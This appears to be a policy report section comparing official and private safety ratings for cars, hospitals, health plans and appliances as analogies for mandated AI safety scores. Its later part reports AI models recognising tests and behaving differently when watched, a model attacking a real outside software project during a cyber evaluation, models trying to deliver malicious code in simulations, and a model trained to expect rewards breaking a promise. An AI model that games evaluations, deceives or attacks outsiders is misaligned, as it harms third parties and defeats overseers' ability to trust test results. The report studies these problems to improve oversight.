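NHTSA and IIHS crash cars in different ways. In NHTSA's frontal test, a car hits a rigid barrier across its full width at 35 mph. In the older IIHS test, 40 per cent of the car's width hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph, according to Automotive Fleet. IIHS later added a small overlap test, in which 25 per cent of the width hits the barrier, according to *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact*. The test imitates a car clipping a tree or a pole.

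The government's star ratings have repeatedly clustered near the top. In 2005, Congress's auditors found that most vehicles received four or five stars, which made them hard to compare and gave carmakers little reason to improve (Automotive Fleet). NHTSA then made high ratings harder to get. Of the first 33 models it rated under the new system in 2010, only two got five stars overall and 28 got four (*New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released*, 2010). By 2019, 98 per cent of tested vehicles again had four or five stars (Kulisch, *Star Safety Ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish*, 2019). NHTSA has since finalised another update, which it planned to introduce with the 2026 model year.

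When official scores cluster near the top, that can be good for drivers if it means nearly all cars have become safer. But the scores then do little to help buyers choose between two cars.

IIHS had the same problem but dealt with it sooner. By 2012 virtually all vehicles earned good ratings in its older frontal test, so it added the small overlap test to cover crashes that were still killing people. It also kept raising the standard for its award. In 2015 a car could win without any technology to prevent frontal crashes. By 2017 a winning car needed an "advanced" system, by 2018 it also needed acceptable headlights, and by 2019 it also needed an acceptable result in a passenger-side small overlap test.

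IIHS has also checked its test against deaths in real crashes, which no AI safety rater has yet been able to do on a similar scale. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor rating.

The best evidence on sales comes from *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025), which analyses about 5.3 million new vehicles sold in Texas, mostly between 2014 and 2019. Safer cars may sell better for other reasons, such as a good reputation, so the study relies on changes in the award criteria. A car with the same crash results could qualify one year and miss out the next. The study estimates that the award raised a model's sales by about 11 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise, with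 a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to about 22 per cent.

An appendix applies a similar method to NHTSA's five-star rating, but its text and table give different results. The text reports a statistically insignificant increase of 8 to 9 per cent, while the table shows an increase of 12 to 13.5 per cent, mostly significant. With either set of figures, the top official rating and the top private one seem to be worth roughly the same to a carmaker.

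This resembles the tie in the green-revenue experiment but is weaker evidence, because Duong and Scott estimated the two effects separately and did not compare a five-star car that missed the award with a four-star car that won it. About 46 per cent of the vehicles in their sales data had the award, and nearly all rated cars had at least four stars, so most disagreements between the two ratings probably involve cars that did well with the government and less well with IIHS.

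IIHS's *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* found that in the week after the Volvo S60 did well in the test, dealers' sales of that model rose by 41 per cent and of all Volvos by 18 per cent. After a similar announcement in 2013, Subaru dealers reported a 14 per cent rise for the Forester, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which had the lowest rating, fell by only 2 per cent (IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*). These figures cover short periods, and IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. Sales also changed more after the good ratings than after the low one, whereas the institutional investors punished a bad official figure and hardly rewarded a good one.

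Neither the official nor the private car rating shows that a heavier car protects its occupants better, because both organisations' frontal tests simulate a collision between two vehicles of equal weight. In Duong and Scott's data on two-car collisions, an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the chance of a death by 0.034 percentage points, against an average of 0.11 per cent. Buyers can't judge this risk from the two ratings, even when they agree.

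Leaving weight out of the ratings may still be good policy. Duong and Scott calculate that including it would lead buyers to choose heavier cars, which would endanger everyone else on the road. A government could likewise have reasons to leave something out of an AI metric even if an individual buyer would want to know it.

### Hospitals

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, gives hospitals one to five stars. For 2026, mortality, safety, readmissions and patients' experience each counted for 22 per cent of the rating and timely, effective care for 12 per cent, according to Advisory Board (2026). A hospital that scores in the bottom quarter for safety can no longer get five stars, however good its other results (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). This rule lowered the ratings of only 15 hospitals in its first year.

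Medicare's hospital star ratings have stayed spread out. In 2026, 12.0 per cent of rated hospitals got five stars and 6.4 per cent got one, according to Medisolv (2026). Medicare sorts hospitals into five groups according to how their scores cluster that year, not by fixed thresholds, so they can't all get five stars by improving together.

Official and private hospital ratings often disagree. In 2023, 2,384 hospitals had both Medicare stars and a letter grade from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospital safety. If an A counts as five stars, a B as four and so on, the two ratings differed by at least one level for 70 per cent of these hospitals and by two or more for 25 per cent.

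Some of that gap arises because Leapfrog is more generous, giving an A to 29 per cent of the hospitals while Medicare gave five stars to only 14 per cent. But generosity alone would not lower the correlation much, and the correlation between the two ratings was just 0.37, compared with an average of 0.54 among ESG raters. The same rough calculation as for ESG ratings implies that Medicare and Leapfrog would rank two randomly chosen hospitals in opposite order more than a third of the time.

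Private raters don't agree with one another either. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?* describes a comparison of four hospital raters. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one rated highly, only 10 per cent were rated highly by another, and none by all four.

Patients nevertheless respond to private rankings. Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, studied the specialist departments that the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranked among America's best. The data covered Medicare patients between 1994 and 2004 and had 446 observations, each of one hospital's department in one year. A department received about 0.9 per cent more non-emergency patients when it rose one place in the national ranking, and 6.8 per cent more when it overtook another hospital in the same state.

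Pope found three reasons to think that patients were responding to the ranking itself rather than to improvements they could see for themselves. The ranking had no significant effect on the number of emergency patients, who rarely choose their hospital. Patient numbers rose mainly after publication, although the data behind the ranking were already one to three years old. Patients also responded to a department's rank even after Pope allowed for the more detailed quality score that the magazine printed beside it.

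The U.S. News ranking did not have to measure care well to be influential. U.S. News said reputation among doctors and the death rate each made up a third of the score. Pope found that reputation explained over 95 per cent of the variation in scores in 2000, while death rates explained less than 1 per cent. An AI rating based mainly on experts' opinions of companies could be just as influential.

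Pope studied only a private score, before Medicare began giving hospitals star ratings. Pope also cites research on an official score, New York State's reports of death rates after heart bypass surgery. David Cutler and two co-authors found that hospitals with significantly worse results than the state average lost patients, while those with significantly better results gained none. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found no change in hospitals' market shares. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that official status is enough to make people pay attention. They don't prove that a magazine's ratings influence patients more than a state's, because the studies covered different patients and periods.

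### Health plans

The closest parallel to a new AI mandate is a 1997 law that required private health plans in Medicare to disclose quality data. Most older Americans used traditional Medicare, but some chose health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which cost patients less but restricted their choice of doctor. In 1999 and 2000, the government mailed 40 million people a handbook with scores for their local HMOs.

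People were already moving to better plans, which they could identify through friends, doctors, their own experience and private ratings. Dafny and Dranove (2005), in *Do Report Cards Tell Consumers Anything They Don't Already Know?*, estimated this trend. If enrolment suddenly departed from it after the mailing, they attributed the change to the official scores. Their data had 8,212 observations from 1994 to 2002, each recording one plan's enrolment in one county in one year.

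People learned something new from the official scores, but what they learned from other sources had a larger effect. Dafny and Dranove simulated a county with two HMOs, one good and one bad, that began with equal market shares. By 2002, learning from other sources had roughly doubled the good plan's share. The official scores had an effect only 17 to 30 per cent as large, partly because the bad plan had few members left to lose when the scores came out. Nationally, the researchers estimated that the scores caused net switching of 3.1 per cent.

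Private ratings seem to have contributed to the earlier learning. U.S. News had rated many of the HMOs that Medicare HMO insurers sold to younger customers. In counties where it had covered an affiliate of every Medicare HMO, the trend towards better plans was nearly twice as strong as elsewhere. But the U.S. News ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the audited quality data, so they mostly agreed with the official scores. The study therefore can't show what people would have done if the magazine had praised a plan that the government rated poorly.

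Of the official scores the researchers tested, only the percentage of members who rated their own care 10 out of 10 clearly affected enrolment. People did not respond to the percentage of women who had had a recent mammogram, an objective measure of preventive care, or to how well members said their doctors communicated. When a mandate gives buyers several scores, they may act on the one that is easiest to relate to, even if experts consider another more important.

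### Appliances

US law requires many appliances to carry an EnergyGuide label, which shows how much the appliance costs to run. The most efficient models may also carry the voluntary Energy Star mark. The two labels allow a comparison between a compulsory number and a simple endorsement, but not between an official rating and a private one, because both are government schemes.

In *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, Newell and Siikamäki (2013) randomly assigned households to see different versions of the EnergyGuide label and asked them to choose between water heaters. If a dollar saved next year is worth 5 per cent less than a dollar today, participants who saw the EnergyGuide label alone undervalued energy savings by a third. For example, they would have paid about $118 extra for a heater that saves $20 a year for 12 years, when those savings are worth about $177 today.

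Resources for the Future's *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior?* reports that adding either the Energy Star mark or a letter grade like the one on European labels closed the gap. This did not necessarily make people's choices better by their own standards, because most participants cared less about future savings than the 5 per cent discount rate implies. Measured against their own discount rates, they overvalued savings by about 35 per cent when shown the mark or the grade.

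European evidence also suggests that people value a good grade for its own sake. In *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, Andor, Gerster and Sommer ran a similar experiment with about 5,000 households. Most participants were willing to pay more for a better efficiency class than its energy savings were worth. The EU's grade is compulsory, so official ratings can also have the advantage of a simple format.

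The simple mark did not contradict the detailed figures in either experiment. They would conflict if, for example, the endorsed heater cost more to run.

### What makes buyers respond to a score

A score can affect a buyer's choice only if models receive different scores. If a government graded AI models on a curve, as Medicare does with hospitals, the top grade would stay scarce, but a developer could lose its grade simply because competitors improved, as with MLCommons's grades. A public hospital that had made the grade a condition of its contract might then have to replace a model that still worked well. The government could avoid this problem by setting a fixed pass mark for contract eligibility and using a relative grade to compare the models that pass.

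A rating's effect depends on its delivery as well as its design. Dafny and Dranove compared how people responded to HMO ratings mailed by Medicare with how retired federal employees responded to ratings they had to find in a magazine or on a website. Relative to HMO enrollment, the Medicare ratings changed the plan choices of more than four times as many people. Dafny and Dranove think direct delivery explains part of the difference. An AI metric on an agency's website might have less effect than one that suppliers must print on the first page of every bid.

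An official score may also arrive too late to change many decisions. Medicare's 2026 hospital stars use some data from July 2021. Hospitals change slowly enough for old data to be somewhat useful, but a similar delay in AI would produce scores for models that developers had already withdrawn. Even an AI metric published without delay would reach buyers who had been using private ratings for years. If those buyers had already avoided the worst models because of the private ratings, the metric would have little effect on sales even if everyone trusted it.

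The people who respond to these scores also have a personal stake in the result. Someone who buys an unsafe car may die in it, and the insurers that fund IIHS pay for the damage. If a model puts a wrong dose in a discharge note, the patient suffers, while the manager who bought the model mainly risks blame. Drivers and patients may therefore care more about a safety score than an AI buyer would.

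Employers that choose health plans for their staff are a better match for our hospital, because they too buy on other people's behalf. Dafny and Dranove note that many employers refuse to deal with a plan that lacks accreditation from the NCQA, a private non-profit. The NCQA also developed the standardised measures that the 1997 law made compulsory for Medicare plans. An AI mandate could likewise adopt a private rater's test, and buyers who trusted that rater would then have less reason to weigh the official score against the private one.

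## Where the comparison with sustainability reporting fails

The experiments with investors are the closest evidence on how people weigh a mandated metric against a private rating. But AI safety scores differ from sustainability figures in ways that affect how well the experiments' results apply to AI buyers. The table lists six differences and the kind of score each one favours.

| Difference | Sustainability | AI safety | Which score it favours |
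|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Revenue counted under a rule | Future behaviour inferred from tests | Neither, but it weakens the mandated metric more |
| Stability | A yearly figure | A product that can change at any time | Private ratings, if the rater retests often |
| Reaction to measurement | Companies can adapt to the rules | Developers can train towards a test, and models can recognise one | Newer and less familiar tests, which are more often private |
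| Withholding | Companies can leave out some bad ratings | Several raters publish without the developer's consent | Private ratings, for models that anyone can use |
| The decision | Investors can hold a little of each company | A buyer often picks one system, and others bear part of the harm | The mandated metric, as a gate |
| Secrecy | Figures are public | Some results may be unsafe to publish | Official testing, though not a published metric |

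### A count and a forecast

An auditor with the same accounts and rules should get roughly the same green revenue figure as the company, unless the company made mistakes or cheated. A safety score is closer to a forecast of how a model will behave, for example in a hospital next month. A government can define the safety test by law, but that doesn't determine how the model will behave afterward.

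A model with a perfect test result can still cause harm. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 test notes without a dangerous error. A model that made such errors in 0.3 per cent of notes would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. At that error rate, a hospital that discharges 50,000 patients a year would get about 150 dangerous notes.

The test must also resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, checked how well some of OpenAI's usual tests predicted changes in ChatGPT's behaviour. The tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release, the tests predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as tossing a coin. Such tests can still expose rare dangers, but they predicted everyday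 behaviour poorly.

Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute then built 100 simulated exercises to see whether models would attack outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went as far as trying to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier, and a buyer who saw only two scores of zero would miss this.

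Governments may prefer to mandate tests of what a model can do, because these are more mature than tests of whether it will misbehave, which UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes as "still nascent". But our hospital mostly needs to know what a model will do with patients' notes.

Green revenue has an advantage over ESG ratings because the law settles what the figure means. A mandated safety metric would lack that advantage because it is a forecast. Private safety ratings are forecasts too, so this doesn't make them more accurate than the metric. Buyers would trust either one only if it predicted harm.

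### Products that change after the test

An AI model can change while keeping the same name, whereas a company's green revenue for 2025 doesn't change after the year ends. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* lists changes that may invalidate earlier tests, including a new version, a different safety filter and revised system instructions, which a model receives before any user's request. After such a change, the vendor's documents may accurately describe only the old system.

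Filters alone can turn one model into two different products. Mythos 5 lacks the safety filters that Anthropic builds into its sibling, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The AI Security Institute also switched off the cybersecurity filters in its later simulations, to see everything the models might do. That is a sensible way to study a model, but a customer who buys the model with its filters needs a result from tests with the filters on.

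Our hospital's supplier could change how Model A behaves without changing the model itself. The supplier might instruct the model to keep notes short, which could lead it to omit a warning about a dose, or might give it a tool for booking appointments. The official score of 80 and the private score of 40 would then both apply to a system that the hospital doesn't use.

Private raters that test every release can keep up with new versions, but they may not notice when a developer quietly changes a filter. A law could require developers to announce such changes, which might help buyers more than the official score does.

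### Developers who train towards the test

A company that wants more green revenue has to change its business or stretch the definition of what counts. A developer can raise a safety score by training its model on requests like those in the test. This training is useful if the model learns to handle all such requests better. But suppose a model refuses 70 of the 100 harmful requests in a test, and its developer trains it on close copies of the 30 it answered. It might then refuse 95 of the original 100 but only 72 of 100 new ones. A buyer would see a 25-point improvement, but the real improvement would be 2 points.

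Four of the five evaluations behind Artificial Analysis's safety index are public, so developers can train their models for them. They would have a stronger reason to train for a mandated metric, because every developer would have to publish its score and contracts might depend on it. A little-known private test could be more informative for a while, until buyers relied on it and developers started training for it too.

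Training can also teach a model to pursue whatever it expects a grader to reward. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on a snapshot of o3, an older OpenAI model, taken late in its training. The researchers trained one copy on documents saying graders reward finishing a task even if that means lying, and another on documents saying graders reward honesty. Both sets of documents said the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

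Both copies then had to promise not to edit a file, although the task required editing it. The copy that expected a reward for finishing broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that expected a reward for honesty. The snapshot was not a finished product, so these rates don't apply to models on sale. But they show how a model could do well on an official honesty test and still be dishonest when it expects a different reward.

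### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that can recognise tests may behave differently in them than in normal use. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did the same, because their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen designed the software to do this, whereas AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by showing each one records of tests and of real use and asking which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that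 Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones within a few months.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but the AI Security Institute's simulations show how recognition can make a score hard to interpret. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3 per cent. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs, but newer Anthropic models recognised such tests much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from test recognition.

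OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nobody real is at risk might attack in a simulation but hold back in real life. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often. They still consider attacks in simulations important evidence, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described its real target as simulated.

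OpenAI's research also found that tests can make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose changed the rate substantially. Telling it the wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

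A small experiment suggests that this may be changing in newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models an exercise in which they could cheat. When peralice added one sentence saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The work took a couple of days and used one exercise, and the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured. The result is still a reason for caution about Fable 5.2's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, although nobody has shown that recognising the test affected that rate.

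Results for other models are mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. When the reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested that the model suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes, compared with 39 per cent otherwise. But the paper reports no systematic effect, and in one episode the model suspected a test and carried out the unsafe instruction because it guessed that it was expected to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

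When recognising a test does change how models behave, test scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Model D acts unsafely in 5 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 30 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 per cent of test cases, its measured rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. Model E never recognises tests and acts unsafely in 20 per cent of cases, both in tests and in real use. Model D gets the better score, but in real use it acts unsafely in 30 per cent of cases, provided it doesn't mistake real work for a test.

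This problem may affect a fixed mandated test more than private tests, because models could learn about the mandated test from public documents in their training data. Private raters can vary their scenarios, but varying them helps little if every scenario still looks artificial.

### Bad results that developers can't hide

The lead that the mandated metric had in the green-revenue experiment disappears when raters publish without the developer's consent, as several AI raters do. Sustainability agencies such as MSCI also rate companies that didn't ask to be rated, so this is partly a difference between AI and the experiment rather than between AI and sustainability reporting.

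Some bad results will stay hidden because a developer that commissions a private audit can often keep the report to itself. A developer can also limit who may use a model. According to iTnews, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation. A rater without an invitation can't test such a model, but a mandate could still require the developer to publish a score.

An evaluator may also choose not to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model's reasoning so often referred to being tested that the results were unreliable. A buyer who saw no rating and assumed the developer had hidden a bad one would be wrong. A mandated metric needs a rule for these cases, such as publishing "no reliable result" instead of a number that looks precise.

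### One purchase, with other people at risk

An investor who can't choose between companies can split €1,000 equally among ten, so that one misleading score affects only €100. But a hospital that buys one model for all its discharge notes exposes every patient to the same mistake. It could have a second model check the notes, but this helps only if the two models make different errors.

Investors can also adjust how much they invest in response to a score. In Janssen and Zhang's experiment, a large disagreement between two ratings would move about €44 out of €1,000. Our hospital can't buy 4 per cent less of Model A. A small change in its opinion usually won't change which model it buys, but could if the two are nearly tied. We therefore can't tell from average effects in investor experiments how many hospitals would switch.

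The hospital also decides on behalf of patients who never see either score. Pollution harms other people too, but one investor's choice of shares affects it only slightly and indirectly. The hospital's choice determines which model writes a patient's instructions for taking medicine at home.

Both features strengthen the case for an official minimum. Without one, a hospital might accept a riskier model for a lower price, since patients would bear much of the harm.

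### Results that are unsafe to publish

Publishing a detailed record of how a model planned a cyberattack might help a criminal and may also identify the intended victims, whereas publishing a company's green revenue doesn't put anyone in danger. After the July incident, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic let a small number of their researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions.

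Governments are better placed than most private raters to run such tests, because they can clear staff to handle secret information. But a mandated metric has to be public, so it might omit the most sensitive results or reduce them to a pass or fail. The White House kept its entire voluntary testing framework out of public view.

A grade based on secret evidence would make a conflict between scores harder to resolve. If Model B's official 60 came from classified tests, our hospital couldn't tell whether the model lost points for helping with weapons or for making errors about medicines, so it would have to trust the score or ignore it. TAIRC recommends that public buyers use confidential annexes, controlled test environments and independent assessors, so that someone acting for the buyer can examine evidence that the public can't see.

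Private raters can sometimes publish a useful number without the dangerous details. FAR.AI, for example, reports how much an attack would cost while withholding some of the attacks.

### What governments and private raters could do

Secret test questions are the most direct defence against training towards a test. US federal agencies already have guidance to run continuing independent tests on data that the vendor doesn't have, according to TAIRC. Private raters such as Gray Swan also keep their questions secret. But a rater that tests a model through the developer's own service sends the developer every question. A government could ban developers from keeping those questions or training on them, so an official body is probably better placed to maintain a large, permanent bank of secret questions.

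Private raters can replace questions faster, and they can keep old and new scores comparable by retesting some older models. If those models averaged 70 on last year's test and average 64 on this year's, the new test is about 6 points harder. A new model's 74 would correspond to about 80 on the old scale, provided the change affects all models equally.

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, because it may recognise the style of a question it has never seen. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models recognise a test alongside their scores on it. Evaluators can learn more about whether a model recognises a test by reading its reasoning, as the AI Security Institute did. Outside raters generally don't have access to that reasoning, so an official body could do this better.

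Another approach is to test models on material from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with earlier ChatGPT models and had a new model write the next reply. This method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the usual tests. It also made some serious errors, predicting one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 at about a twentieth of its eventual rate. The study left out business customers' conversations, so its results may not apply to use in a hospital.

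Private raters don't have developers' records of user conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often AI models misbehave. The predictions were within about three times the true rate on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. Private raters could therefore use public conversations to compare chatbots. A government could require developers to run the better test, on their own data, and let an inspector check the results.

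A private rater or the buyer's own staff are well suited to testing the deployed configuration, because no official body could test every combination of model, instructions and tools. Our hospital could hire an assessor to run Model A inside its records system on old cases with the names removed. The government could still publish a standard test procedure so that different hospitals' results were comparable.

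Setting expiry dates for scores is mainly a job for governments, which can require developers to report changes and can withdraw outdated scores. A law might make a score expire after six months or after any material change, whichever came first. It would need an exception for bad scores so that a developer could not escape one by making a trivial update. Private raters could retest the new version while buyers waited for an official result. US guidance also encourages agencies to secure the right to go back to the previous version if a new one fails its performance standards.

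Incident data would show what happened in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight should depend less on pre-release testing and more on live monitoring and incident handling. Developers can also turn incidents into better tests. OpenAI built tests from failures in its own use of a model and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment.

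Governments are better placed to collect this data because they can compel developers and hospitals to report. They would also need to know how much each model is used. If Model A caused 30 incidents in 10 million notes and Model B caused 12 in 1 million, Model B had fewer incidents but four times the incident rate. A model could also look worse because the hospitals using it report incidents more carefully. Private raters could use the published data to check which test scores had predicted harm, although a newly released model would have no record to check.
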